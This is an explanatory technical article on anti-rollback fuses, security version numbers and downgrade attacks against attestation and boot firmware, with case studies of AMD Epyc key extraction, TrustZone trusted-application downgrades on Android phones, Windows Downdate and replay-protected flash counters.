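# Anti-rollback fuses and downgrade attacks on attestation firmware

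## How old signed firmware undermines a patched chip

NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) defines firmware as low-level software that controls a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. Many processors can sign statements about the firmware they are running, so that a remote party can decide whether to trust the machine. This is called remote attestation. Cloud customers use it to check a server before they send it confidential data. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), which proposes licensing AI chips through their firmware, relies on remote attestation to confirm that chip owners have installed an update.

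When attestation firmware has a flaw, the chip's maker fixes it by issuing a new version. Copies of the old version still carry the maker's valid signature, so the owner of a chip without further protection can load one again. Loading an old version to exploit a flaw that has since been fixed is called a downgrade attack, or rollback attack. One remedy is the anti-rollback fuse, a bit on the chip that can change only once. A set of these fuses stores the lowest firmware version that the chip will start.

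### From the boot ROM to an attestation report

The first code a chip runs is its boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. The boot ROM reads the next program from flash memory, often a separate component on the circuit board, and checks it before starting it. Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes this check for Arm's small processors. Each firmware image comes with a manifest that gives its size, version, hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) and signature. The boot code recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with the maker's public key. If anyone has altered the image, the check fails and the chip does not run it. Each program that starts then checks the next one, and the whole chain of checks is called secure boot.

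With attestation, each program in the boot sequence also records a hash of the next program, called a measurement, before starting it. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example in which the ROM measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter its own measurement. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open design for the security block inside data-centre chips, follows the same pattern. Its ROM authenticates, measures and starts the first firmware, and each later stage records its successor's measurement before running it. Measurement only records which programs ran, so the chip still relies on secure boot to control which ones may run.

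An attestation report brings these records together. It typically identifies the chip, lists the measurements and firmware versions, and gives security settings such as whether debugging is on. The chip signs the report with an attestation key that only the chip should hold. It derives this key from a root seed, a secret that the maker stores in the chip at manufacture. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key so that others can check that a signature came from a real chip. The verifier, which may be a customer, a cloud service or the maker, receives the report and decides whether to accept it. It follows the certificates back to the maker, checks the signature, and compares the contents with values that the maker has published as good.

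### What a signature leaves out

A signature on firmware shows that the maker issued it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is the latest version or one the maker still recommends. After the maker releases a patch, the signature on the flawed version is still valid because neither the file nor the key has changed. *Downgrade Attack on TrustZone* (2017) describes how an attacker can exploit this in the protected area of Arm processors. After an update, the attacker replaces one of the small security programs with its earlier version, which passes the signature check and brings back the flaw.

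The IETF's *RFC 9124*, which covers firmware updates for connected devices, lists an "old, but valid" image as a separate threat and gives it a remedy other than the signature. Every update must carry a sequence number, and the device must reject any update whose number is smaller than one it already holds.

A fresh attestation report does not imply fresh firmware either. To prevent an owner from replaying an old report, the verifier can send an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the chip includes in what it signs. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, a matching nonce shows that the chip signed after the nonce was created. But a chip running three-year-old firmware can sign a nonce created one second ago, so a match does not show that the firmware is current.

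Makers therefore put a security version number (SVN), separate from the ordinary release number, in the signed firmware and raise it when they fix a security flaw. *CoRIM* (Birkholz, 2026), a draft format for the reference data that makers supply to verifiers, describes a release version that changes with most updates and an SVN that typically changes only when an update matters for security. Ban's reason for separating them is that an owner can still return to an earlier release after a bad update, provided that both releases have the same SVN. The signature must cover the SVN, since otherwise an owner could relabel old firmware as new. Most chips run several firmware components, and the TCB (trusted computing base) version is the set of SVNs for all the components that a report's trustworthiness depends on.

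The chip may have a minimum SVN for booting firmware, and the verifier may have a separate one for accepting reports. In Birkholz's draft, the maker can publish the verifier's minimum, and any version below it counts as unsafe for normal use. A version that meets the minimum may still be acceptable even if it isn't the newest.

### The owner as adversary

Here the attacker is the device's owner, although firmware security often assumes that the owner wants the device patched. The owner may be a cloud provider whose customers want protection from it, or a state that has promised others to keep its AI chips patched. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many uses of attestation the owner must not be able to extract the keys, because an owner who holds them can forge reports. Some common safeguards also fail when the owner is the attacker. For example, the IETF suggests asking the user to confirm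 an update that is past its expiry date. This helps against an intruder on the network, but if the user is the attacker, the device needs confirmation from a trusted server instead.

This owner controls all the software on the host machine and can write anything to the flash memory without much skill. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019), a study of AMD's Epyc server processors, describes two ways to do this. One is to attach a programming device to the flash chip. The other is to use the motherboard vendor's update tool, which works remotely and on some boards accepts unsigned images.

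In the hardest case, the owner also attacks the hardware, for example by disturbing the chip's power supply as it compares versions. The threat model for Caliptra includes this kind of interference and lists two routes for rollback attacks, which are placing an older version on the boot medium and bypassing the version check during boot. CHIPS Alliance leaves attacks that open the chip's package out of scope, though an owner with a laboratory could attempt them. The owner does not have the maker's signing key or any means of breaking the cryptography.

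### One chip, two versions

Suppose a chip runs firmware with SVN 4, and a flaw in this firmware lets the owner read out the attestation key. The maker fixes the flaw and releases SVN 5. The chip has no protection against downgrades, and its attestation key is the same under every firmware version.

The owner installs SVN 5 as asked, and the chip passes the verifier's check. A month later, the owner writes SVN 4 back into the flash memory and restarts. The old firmware's signature is still valid, so the boot ROM runs it. The owner then uses the flaw to copy the attestation key. Whether or not the owner reinstalls SVN 5, they can now compose any attestation report, set its SVN to 5, include the verifier's latest nonce, and sign it on an ordinary computer, and the verifier cannot tell it from a real one.

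Buhren and colleagues did something close to this with the first Epyc series, called Naples. AMD had already patched the flaws they used, but the chips accepted any firmware version with AMD's signature. The researchers extracted the attestation keys of three processors and confirmed that the keys were genuine by making signatures that validated against AMD's own certificates. Each key stays valid for the life of its processor, whatever firmware runs later. A stolen key also endangers servers that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who can start migrating a customer's virtual machine could use the key to pose as a genuine destination. The fully patched source server would then export the virtual machine's memory in a form that the attacker can decrypt.

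AMD told the researchers that it could block the old versions by changing a fuse setting on the chip, so that the chip would check firmware against a different signing key. The researchers examined firmware from five motherboard vendors and found no sign that AMD had made this change. It would also have come too late to protect attestation keys that had already leaked.

### Three defences

The most direct defence is to make the chip refuse old firmware. Once SVN 5 is in place, fuses raise the chip's minimum version to 5, and SVN 4 no longer boots. *How Azure Sphere prevents rollback attacks* (PennyO, 2020) describes such a scheme in Microsoft's platform for connected devices. The bootloader compares the number of blown fuses with the number expected for the new operating system. If more have blown, the software is too old, and the device falls back to the last good version. Because the supply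 of fuses is limited, Microsoft blows one only when necessary.

In the example, the fuses stop the owner from going back to SVN 4 after the minimum has risen. They do not protect against the use of a key that the owner copied while SVN 4 was current, because blowing a fuse does not change the key. They also have no effect on an owner who never installs SVN 5, because that chip's minimum is still 4. The verifier cannot read the fuses remotely, so *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* recommends that the attestation report include the chip's minimum version.

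Another approach lets the old firmware run but prevents it from signing as the new version. The chip derives its attestation key from both the root seed and the SVN, so firmware at SVN 4 cannot obtain the key for SVN 5. Buhren and colleagues proposed version-bound keys of this kind for later AMD processors. The owner in the example can still load SVN 4 and steal its key, but the maker's certificate for that key lists SVN 4. This holds even if the theft took place before the patch existed. It fails if the flaw exposes the root seed itself, so the proposed design lets only the boot ROM read the seed. The verifier must also check the version in the certificate, because otherwise it will accept the old key along with the new.

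The remaining defence is for the verifier to set its own minimum version to 5 and reject anything lower. This needs no change to the chip, and the verifier can raise the minimum at any time. Azure Sphere devices must attest every 24 hours, and Microsoft's service can class their software as valid but not trusted. Such a device receives a certificate that lets it fetch an update, but not the one it needs to reach other services. Policy by itself catches an owner who runs SVN 4 and reports it truthfully. It is useless against an owner who has copied a key that works for every version, because that owner can forge a report containing a 5. AMD's customers had a weak form of this defence. They could require a minimum version of the firmware's interface, but the firmware itself enforced the requirement, and Buhren and colleagues point out that a modified copy could report any version.

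Version-bound keys and verifier policy therefore do little against a hostile owner unless they are used together. Of the three defenses, only fuses keep the flawed code from running at all, which matters when the flaw does damage without any attestation report, for instance by exposing data already on the machine. Fuses are also less selective. PennyO notes that attestation lets Microsoft withdraw trust from a single file or release, while a blown fuse blocks everything before a given version. Azure Sphere combines fuses with policy but has no version-bound key. Its attestation key dates from manufacture and is kept in hardware that no software can read. If that key leaked, Microsoft would have to notice and stop trusting the device altogether.

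### Rolling back the number itself

A chip's minimum firmware version protects it only if the owner cannot lower that version. *CWE-1328*, an entry in the public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, covers this failure under the title "Security Version Number Mutable to Older Versions". Three Intel employees submitted the entry in 2020, and MITRE last revised it in October 2026. An adversary who can lower the stored number can load vulnerable firmware, and MITRE rates the likelihood of this as high. An adversary who can raise the number can block all future updates, so even a number that can only increase needs strict access control. MITRE advises storing the number in fuses and testing the protection by trying to change the number and load older images. MITRE assumes that the chip stores a version number and compares it, which Naples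 did not do.

Rolling back data is a different attack from rolling back firmware. In *Rollbaccine*, Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN and keeps the count on disk. An attacker can crash the machine, restore an earlier copy of the disk and restart to get the guesses back. The program is up to date and its signature is valid, but its data are old. Anti-rollback fuses for firmware do not prevent this attack. Encrypting the disk or storing hashes on it does not help either, because the attacker restores the whole disk, including the hashes. To counter the attack, Chu and colleagues built a system that copies disk writes to other machines and recovers the lost state from them.

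The two attacks combine when a chip keeps its minimum version in ordinary flash memory. The owner can then restore an old copy of the whole memory, containing both firmware with SVN 4 and a minimum of 4, and the old firmware passes the version check. Ban therefore requires a separate counter wherever an attacker can access the storage. Only trusted code may increase this counter, nothing may decrease it, and it must keep its value without power for the lifetime of the device.

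## Deciding which firmware the version check must cover

A minimum version protects only the firmware that the chip compares with it, even if nobody can lower that minimum. The maker therefore first has to list every component that can affect an attestation report and check whether an older signed copy of each would load.

The version check should cover components with a direct role in attestation, such as the boot stages that measure the next program and the firmware that uses the attestation key. It should also cover components whose access lets them interfere with attestation. For example, firmware that can write to the memory where the chip collects its measurements can change a report without touching the code that signs it. Settings matter too, and CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to measure configuration that could expose customers' data, such as debug access.

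The version check may also need to cover firmware that is no longer running. Caliptra can switch to new firmware without restarting, and CHIPS Alliance considers a chip that goes from version A to a flawed version B and then to version C. While B runs, it can alter stored measurements that C later reports. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative record of every version run since power-on, which B cannot erase. Without such a record, attestation would not reveal that an old version ran briefly before the current one.

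### One version number or many

The simplest design gives a whole bundle of firmware one shared SVN. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* uses this as the baseline for chips built around Caliptra. Caliptra's firmware has its own SVN. For the rest of the chip's firmware, the maker signs a manifest that can list up to 127 components and carries a single SVN, which Caliptra compares with a minimum version in fuses. To reinstall an old component, the owner must also reinstall the old manifest that lists it, and Caliptra rejects that manifest because its SVN is too low. New components get this protection automatically from their first release.

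The drawback is that once the maker raises the shared minimum after fixing one component, owners can no longer return to an earlier release of any component in the bundle, including those that had no flaw. If several companies supply the components, they also have to agree on each increase.

Separate SVNs avoid this, but the chip then has to identify each component reliably and find the right minimum for it. Caliptra offers this as an option. The maker adds a second table, the component manifest, to the firmware of the control unit that loads the other components. Each entry gives a component's identifier, its SVN and the minimum SVN the maker wants in the fuses. The maker also builds a table into both the ROM and the control unit's firmware to assign each identifier to a fuse slot. Before loading a component, the control unit looks up its SVN and rejects the component if the slot holds a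 higher number.

Several components can share a slot, which saves fuses. CHIPS Alliance considers this suitable for components that always update together. Every release must set the same minimum SVN for all of them, and the specification makes the maker's build system responsible for checking this. If one component's minimum rises to 5 while another in the same slot is still at SVN 4, the chip will reject the second component's current firmware.

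### Components without a check

The specification is unusually open about what happens when part of this arrangement is missing.

| What is missing or changed | What the chip does | What the owner can load |
|---|---|---|
| A component has no fuse slot | Logs a warning and skips that component's own check | Any version in a bundle that meets the shared minimum |
| The firmware contains no component manifest | Skips the separate check for every component | Any version in a bundle that meets the shared minimum |
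| The maker has supplied no code for reading the SVN in a component's file | Logs a warning and relies on the SVN in the component manifest | Nothing older, unless the manifest gives the wrong number |
| Someone has blown the fuse that disables rollback protection | Makes no version checks | Any signed version |

CHIPS Alliance allows the chip to skip the component-specific version check for a component without a slot, so that makers can ship new components without breaking the boot process. The shared minimum still applies, but it helps only if the maker raises it. Suppose the maker fixes a flaw in the power-management firmware and raises that component's SVN from 4 to 5, but leaves the shared SVN unchanged so that owners can keep older releases of everything else. If the power-management firmware has no slot, the owner can restore the whole previous bundle, including the flaw, and the chip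 will log a warning but still start.

The specification's rules also leave a gap for components that do have slots. If the previous bundle dates from before the maker adopted the component manifest, the control unit finds no manifest in it and skips all the separate checks, regardless of the fuse values. The maker can close the gap by raising the shared minimum in the release that introduces the component manifest. The manifest's own SVN only stops an owner from restoring an earlier manifest with weaker entries.

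A fuse can exist without a check that uses it. Caliptra's fuse map, for example, reserves a field for the SVN of one key manifest, and the ROM copies the value into a register, but no code currently compares it with anything.

An inspector can check part of the version coverage from outside the device. According to CHIPS Alliance, one of Caliptra's certificates gives both the minimum SVN set in the fuses and the SVN of the running firmware, but only for Caliptra itself. The certificate also includes a hash that depends on whether the anti-rollback disable fuse is blown. The inspector needs the fuse map and the component manifest to find out which other components have a minimum SVN.

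### Old trusted applications on updated phones

Most of the evidence on what happens when a version check covers only some components comes from phones. Many phones handle fingerprints, payments and encryption keys in TrustZone, the protected area of Arm processors. The small security programs that run there, called trusted applications, are stored among the phone's ordinary files, where anyone who controls Android can replace them.

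*Downgrade Attack on TrustZone* reports tests on the Google Nexus 5 and Nexus 6, the Samsung Galaxy S7 and the Huawei Mate 9. All four phones loaded old trusted applications on an updated system. On the Nexus 6, the researchers restored an old version of the program that protects films from copying, then gained higher privileges inside the protected area through a flaw that Google's update had fixed. On the Nexus 5, they could also restore older versions of the protected operating system and the bootloader.

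The phone did not compare versions when it loaded a program. Qualcomm's format had a field for this comparison, but it was set to 0 in most of the images that the researchers examined. An inspector could have noticed this by reading the field in two successive releases. Phone vendors replied that a full fix would take too many resources, especially for old devices, that an attacker would also need other flaws, and that some users want to downgrade. The argument about other flaws is weak when the owner is the attacker, since the owner may already control Android and has old flaws to choose from. Samsung said that it supported a fix from the Galaxy S8 onwards.

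In *Spill the TeA* (2024), Busch, Mao and Payer measured the industry's progress on rollback protection. They collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from five vendors, which together had over 65% of the Android market. The images contained 35,541 copies of 293 distinct trusted applications. The researchers tracked each application's version counter from release to release and compared the changes with 37 publicly known vulnerabilities.

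| Vendor | Phone models | Counter increases | Models whose newest firmware still accepts a known vulnerable application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 22 | 190 | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Oppo | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Vivo | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Transsion | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Only about 0.5% of the copies came with a counter increase, all of them from Samsung. A higher counter blocked only 22 of the copies with known flaws. The study reports 265 vulnerable applications that would still load on the newest firmware, although its figures for the separate groups of phones add up to 307. Either way, 29 of the 51 models were exposed. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers could only look for published flaws. The count for Transsion is zero because they found no known vulnerable applications on its phones, which doesn't show that the phones were protected.

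The researchers also tried the attack on four fully updated phones. All 21 known vulnerable applications they tried on a Samsung S9, a Samsung S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A loaded, as did old applications with no published flaw on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11. The S10 refused one application whose counter Samsung had raised, so the mechanism worked where Samsung had used it. Samsung had said that it supported the fix from the S8 onward, yet the S9, a later phone, loaded all five of its vulnerable applications.

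The cause differed between platforms. BeanPod, the protected system on some Xiaomi phones, has no counter in its file format, so no update to an application could have helped. Other systems had counters that the vendors never raised. On its older phones, Samsung raised counters for some applications and models but not others. It fixed a flaw in the copy-protection program on several models but raised the counter only on the A10, so the S10, A40 and S20, which used the same code, still accepted the old version. An attacker who saw the A10's counter rise could also infer that the old program had a serious flaw and try it on the other models.

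The list of components has to include every program that the chip would accept, which means everything the maker has signed with a key that the chip still trusts. A list based on the latest firmware image would have missed two kinds of vulnerable application that phones loaded in the study. Vendors had dropped some from their current firmware, but the phones still loaded the old copies. The Redmi 9A also loaded one from another model that its own firmware had never included.

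Google instead turned off separate loading on the Pixel 6 and later phones, which were not part of the sample. Trusted applications on those phones arrive only as part of a signed firmware image, so Google no longer needs a counter for each program, but it gave up support for other companies' trusted applications.

Samsung told Busch and colleagues that it protects models released after the Galaxy S22 but could not extend the change to the phones they had reported. The researchers saw regular counter increases on the S21 and S22. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and MediaTek had not replied to questions about their plans when the study came out. *Not To Be Trusted*, which 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp presented at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, showed that a fully updated Redmi Note 11 still loaded an old application with a flaw that was no longer in the current version. The presenters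 combined the old copy with a further flaw in BeanPod to reach the highest privilege level of the protected area.

Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) found in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* that secure updates for protected applications were still largely absent from designs based on RISC-V, an open processor standard. Their toolkit uses a certificate to tie each program to a software identifier and a version number. The chip needs the identifier to recognise two files as versions of the same program and determine which minimum version applies.

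### Windows Downdate

An attack can move to whatever the maker has left uncovered. Windows is an example, although it is not attestation firmware. In 2023, malware called BlackLotus restored an old Windows boot manager to bypass secure boot, and Microsoft responded by protecting the boot process against downgrades. *Windows Downdate* (2024) describes how Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, then looked for similar protection elsewhere in Windows and found none.

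Windows Update verifies the files in an update, writes a list of replacements to make, and carries them out at the next restart. Leviev found that, after the verification, an administrator could substitute a list that replaced current files with genuine Microsoft files from earlier releases. Leviev used this method to restore old drivers and an old kernel, then to downgrade parts of virtualization-based security (VBS), which isolates passwords and security checks from the rest of Windows. Leviev installed older versions of the process that guards credentials, the isolated kernel, and the hypervisor beneath them, including a two-year-old version of the hypervisor.

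Afterwards Windows reported that it was fully up to date. Leviev had also altered the update program to install empty updates and the repair tool to find nothing wrong. An inspector could not have detected the downgrade from the machine's update status, and would have had to compare the versions of the files Windows loaded with those in the current release.

Leviev also found that if a VBS file was invalid, Windows would start without VBS, even on machines with a firmware lock meant to keep it on. Like Caliptra's rule for components without a slot, this lets the machine run without the check. An optional setting makes the machine fail to start instead, but Microsoft documented it only in September 2024.

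SafeBreach told Microsoft about the attack in February 2024, and Microsoft registered two vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *OS Downgrade Vulnerability* (2024) dates the fixes to 13 August and 8 October of that year. The August fix for VBS was a list of blocked versions that administrators had to turn on. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-21302* (2024), Microsoft completed its protections on 8 July 2025 and extended them to older versions of Windows two days later.

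Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024, last revised December 2025) describes the current arrangement. Windows now blocks old VBS files by default, but only for the current boot session, and a machine can still start after its owner uninstalls the update. Administrators can add a stricter policy with a lock in the motherboard's firmware. Windows then does not start if someone removes the policy or restores an older one, although anyone who can turn off secure boot can remove the lock. On some recent versions of Windows, the keys to VBS-protected data also work only with the matching policy, apart from a grace period of one version. Microsoft's attestation services read the policy version from the boot log and do not certify a machine as healthy if that version is too old.

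These measures centre on VBS, and the method of taking over Windows Update still worked after the first fixes. SafeBreach's *An Update on Windows Downdate* (late October 2024) reports that Microsoft had left it unpatched because Microsoft does not count an administrator gaining control of the kernel as crossing a security boundary. Leviev used the method on a fully patched Windows 11 machine to restore an old copy of the component that checks drivers' signatures, which made it possible to load unsigned drivers again. Microsoft's boundary offers no protection against a hostile owner, who is an administrator from the start.

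VBS would have blocked this attack, but by default an administrator can switch it off. Microsoft's *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices* (2026) announced that updates from October 2026 would gradually turn on a related protection for kernel code on more machines, and VBS itself on some of them. That should help against intruders, but a hostile owner may be able to turn the protections off.

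### A test for completeness

A reader can put five questions to a chip's documentation.

1. Which programs and settings can change an attestation report or reach the key that signs it? The answer should include programs that load after boot, programs that the maker has discontinued, and programs for other products that the chip would accept.
2. Where does each one carry its SVN, which stored minimum does the chip compare it with, and which code makes the comparison?
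3. What does the chip do if a component has no minimum, or if the table of minimums is missing? It should refuse to load the component.
4. Has the maker raised the number after past security fixes?
5. Can any setting turn the check off, and does the attestation report reveal that setting?

NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* gives enough detail to try this on the Jetson Orin, a series of small computer modules. The processor has too few fuses to cover every component separately, so NVIDIA reserves them for one configuration table, which holds the minimum SVNs for 15 other components, including the main bootloader and the trusted operating system. If any of these components has an SVN below its minimum, the device stops booting.

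The default settings provide less protection than the design allows. All the version numbers start at 0, and the company that builds a product around the module has to raise them. The boot software does not raise the table's own minimum version unless someone has blown a separate opt-in fuse. Until then, an owner can restore an old table together with the old components, and every comparison succeeds. The list also omits MB1, the program that checks the table, so a reader would still have to find out what stops an owner from loading an old copy of MB1.

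## Storing the minimum version so that it cannot be lowered

The chip must store the minimum version of each component it checks somewhere the owner cannot lower it. Makers have four main options.

| Where the number is kept | Who could reset it | What it costs | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses on the chip | Nobody, short of a laser or voltage attack on the chip | At least one fuse for every increase | After a fixed number of increases, such as 32 or 255 |
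| Replay-protected counter in external flash | Anyone who steals the key that the processor and flash share, or finds a fault in either | A special flash chip, paired with the processor at the factory | After about 4.3 billion increases |
| Counter in a separate security module | Anyone who can delete the counter or forge the module's replies | An extra chip, and boot code that can communicate with it securely | Never in practice |
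| Server that signs each installation | Whoever controls the server's signing key | A permanent service and a network connection for every update | When the service closes |

Only the fuses are inside the chip that compares the versions. With the other options, the chip also has to check that the minimum version it receives is not forged or outdated.

### How a fuse stores a bit

A typical on-chip fuse is a narrow strip of metal or a metal-silicon compound. It conducts well at first, which the chip reads as 0. To set the bit, the chip sends a brief, unusually large current through the strip. The current heats the strip and pushes its metal atoms along, a process called electromigration, until the resistance is many times higher. From then on, a sensing circuit reads the high resistance as 1.

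Some chips use antifuses, which start as a thin layer of insulation. A high voltage breaks down the insulation and leaves a permanent conducting path. Both designs change the material itself, and the chip has no circuit that could undo the change. Flash memory, by contrast, stores a bit as trapped electric charge, which the chip can remove.

NXP's *Fuse Usage on i.MX Devices* (2026) warns product makers that a mistake in programming the fuses can permanently disable features or the whole device. Inspectors have a different problem, which is confirming that the fuses are irreversible. The fuse controller in Open Se Cura's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* is open source, but the block containing the fuses is proprietary. For Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* similarly places an open controller on top of a fuse block that depends on the manufacturing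 process. An inspector can study the controller's design but has to rely on the supplier, or on laboratory tests, for evidence about the fuses.

### Counting with bits that cannot go back

Computers normally store numbers in binary, which needs few bits, but raising a binary number often means changing a 1 back to a 0, which fuses cannot do. Thermometer encoding instead sets one more bit for each increase and leaves the earlier ones alone. The bits fill up from one end, like the liquid in a thermometer, and the chip counts the set bits to find the minimum version.

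| Minimum version | Plain binary | Can fuses make this step in binary? | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | Starting point | 0000 |
| 1 | 0001 | Yes | 0001 |
| 2 | 0010 | No, the last bit would have to return to 0 | 0011 |
| 3 | 0011 | Yes, if the chip could have reached 2 | 0111 |
| 4 | 0100 | No, two bits would have to return to 0 | 1111 |

If a chip with a binary minimum of 1 blew the second fuse, the minimum would become 0011, which is 3. This would skip version 2, and blowing the other two fuses in order would give 7 and then 15. Four fuses allow at most four increases under any encoding, because each increase blows at least one fuse. Thermometer encoding allows all four without skipping a version. CHIPS Alliance calls its version of this encoding one-hot, although engineers often use that term for a pattern in which exactly one bit is 1.

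A thermometer counter needs many fuses. The chipmaker Microchip describes one that uses 255 bits to hold the minimum firmware revision, a range that would fit in 8 bits of flash memory. The hardware decodes the counter into an ordinary 8-bit number, which firmware can read but not overwrite.

Thermometer encoding also tolerates power cuts, which a hostile owner can cause at any moment. If the power fails while Caliptra is blowing a fuse, the stored minimum cannot fall, and the ROM tries again at the next start.

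### Three fuses for one bit

A fuse may fail to blow and still read 0. In a thermometer counter, this lowers the minimum by one, so the chip accepts a version that the maker meant to block. CHIPS Alliance therefore recommends storing each version bit in three fuses, unless the hardware already has redundancy. Caliptra combines the three with OR, so the bit reads 1 if any of the fuses reads 1.

Taking the OR of the three fuses is less likely to misread a blown bit as 0 than the more familiar majority vote. Suppose each blown fuse has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reading 0, independently of the others. OR gives a wrong 0 only if all three fuses misread, a one-in-a-billion chance. A majority vote gives a wrong 0 if at least two misread, which has a chance of about three in a million.

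Combining three redundant fuses with OR does worse than a majority vote if an unblown fuse wrongly reads 1, because that single error raises the minimum version. CHIPS Alliance still prefers OR because fuses are far more likely to stick at 0 than to change to 1 by themselves. Security is another reason to prefer OR, since a false 0 can let a hostile owner load firmware with a known flaw, which is worse than a false 1 making the chip reject good firmware.

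Error-correcting codes, the usual protection for stored data, don't work for these counters. Their check bits are calculated from the whole field, so when the chip blows another version fuse, some check bits may have to change from 1 back to 0, which fuses can't do. CHIPS Alliance expects the integrity check to fail in most cases once the chip has blown two bits.

### How long the fuses last

The number of increases a counter allows is the number of fuses divided by the number of copies of each bit, rounded down. With one copy of each bit, 32 fuses allow 32 increases, which last eight years at one increase per quarter. With three copies, they allow ten increases, which last two and a half years.

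| Fuses | Copies of each bit | Increases | Years at one increase a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 32 | 3 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 96 | 3 | 32 | 8 |
| 128 | 1 | 128 | 32 |
| 128 | 3 | 42 | 10.5 |

CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* advises multiplying the raw number of bits by the number of copies, so a designer who wants 32 increases with triple storage needs 96 fuses. Sixteen components, each with its own minimum of this kind, would need 1,536 fuses, which helps to explain why NVIDIA keeps most of the Jetson Orin's minimums in a table and why Caliptra lets components share a slot.

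Caliptra's fuse map sets aside 128 bits for the minimum version of its own runtime firmware, and another 128 for the bundle that contains the rest of the chip's firmware. Slots for individual components are smaller. In the sample configuration, each has 32 fuses and holds an 8-bit counter, which takes up 24 fuses because each bit is stored three times. At one increase a quarter, the counter would be full after two years.

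CHIPS Alliance considers it rare for a chip to run out of fuses, because a maker can raise the SVN of its firmware without raising the minimum in the fuses. The maker can also let one increase cover several fixes. A maker that promises to block every flawed version promptly will therefore use up a chip's fuses much faster than one that blocks only the worst.

When the fuses run out, the chip keeps working and enforces the highest minimum it can store, but it can no longer raise that minimum to block newer firmware found to be flawed. Suppose a component's counter stops at 10 and researchers then find a flaw in the firmware with SVN 10. The maker can still issue a patch, but the patched firmware must also carry SVN 10, because Caliptra rejects a component entry whose SVN does not fit in its fuse slot. The chip will then boot either version. A verifier would have to compare their measurements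 to tell them apart, because their SVNs are the same.

The maker could retire the signing key, as AMD proposed for Naples, if the chip has fuses for switching to another key. All firmware signed with the old key would then stop booting, so the maker would have to re-sign the good versions with the new key.

A mistake can also use up the fuses early. If a maker accidentally signs a bundle with SVN 30 instead of 3, a chip that installs it may blow 27 extra fuses, and every later release will need an SVN of at least 30. Caliptra can limit the damage with a fuse field that caps the bundle's SVN. The minimum stays in place when the chip is sold.

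### Counters in external flash

Some flash chips contain counters that are meant only to go up. The industry standard for them, Replay Protected Monotonic Counters (RPMC), dates from 2021 and closely follows a document Intel wrote in 2013. At the factory, the processor and the flash chip receive a shared secret key. To raise a counter, the processor sends a request authenticated with a key derived from this secret. To read it, the processor sends a nonce, and the flash chip returns the nonce and the counter value with a signature.

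These counters hold 32-bit numbers, so they will not run out in normal use. At four increases a year, they would last about a billion years. They are vulnerable because the flash chip is a separate part on the circuit board, and the owner can remove it or insert other electronics between it and the processor.

*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) is the first public security analysis of these counters in PCs on the market. It covers the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security module that guards keys and limits how often someone can guess a PIN. In many PCs the TPM is firmware that runs inside the processor and has no permanent storage of its own, so it encrypts its data, including the number of wrong guesses, and stores them in the flash chip on the circuit board. The owner cannot read or alter the encrypted data but can restore an old copy. If the PC does not detect this,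 the owner gets the used guesses back, as in the example from Chu and colleagues.

The researchers first tried this plain restoration on nine systems.

| System | Year | Processor | Uses replay-protected counters | Detected the restored memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel NUC board | 2015 | Intel | No | Yes |
| ASUS TUF Gaming B450-Plus | 2019 | AMD | No | No |
| Lenovo IdeaPad 5 Pro | 2021 | AMD | Yes | Yes |
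| Lenovo ThinkPad T15 | 2021 | Intel | Yes | Yes |
| MSI PRO B760M-P | 2024 | Intel | No | Yes |
| MSI PRO B850-P | 2024 | AMD | No | No |
| Framework Laptop 13 | 2024 | Intel | Yes | Yes |
| HP OmniBook 3 | 2025 | AMD | Yes | Yes |
| Acer Aspire 14 AI | 2025 | Intel | No | Yes |

The seven systems that detected the old data discarded it and started with an empty TPM. The two that did not detect it were AMD desktops without replay-protected counters. Intel's systems passed even without such counters, probably because Intel's security processor keeps its own counter. Two desktops are a small sample, but Werling and colleagues conclude that AMD's processors probably lack this protection unless the flash chip provides it.

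### Two ways past the counters

The researchers then defeated the counters on two of the laptops that had passed. The HP was vulnerable because AMD's firmware asked the flash chip to raise the counter but did not read it back to confirm the increase. The chip's acknowledgement is unsigned, so a board placed between the processor and the flash chip could drop the request and report success. The counter therefore still matched the old data. This attack works with any make of flash chip.

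On the Framework laptop, the cause was the Winbond flash chip. Briefly disturbing the chip's power supply made it leak the key it uses to sign counter values, which let the researchers forge any value. Intel's firmware made this easier by deriving the same key at every start, so they had to extract it only once. All the Winbond chips the researchers tested had the fault, which they consider a design flaw.

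Without the limit on guesses, short PINs offered little protection. Trying every four-digit Windows PIN would take at most 40 hours on the HP, compared with 69 days under the lockout that Microsoft documents. For a six-digit PIN protecting an encrypted disk on the Framework, the maximum fell from 19 years to 20 days. The 40-hour and 20-day figures are calculated from measured speeds. For the demonstrations, the researchers chose PINs that their equipment would reach after 236 attempts. The attacker has to open the computer and remove the flash chip, but the added hardware costs a few euros, according to TU Berlin's announcement of the study, *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026).

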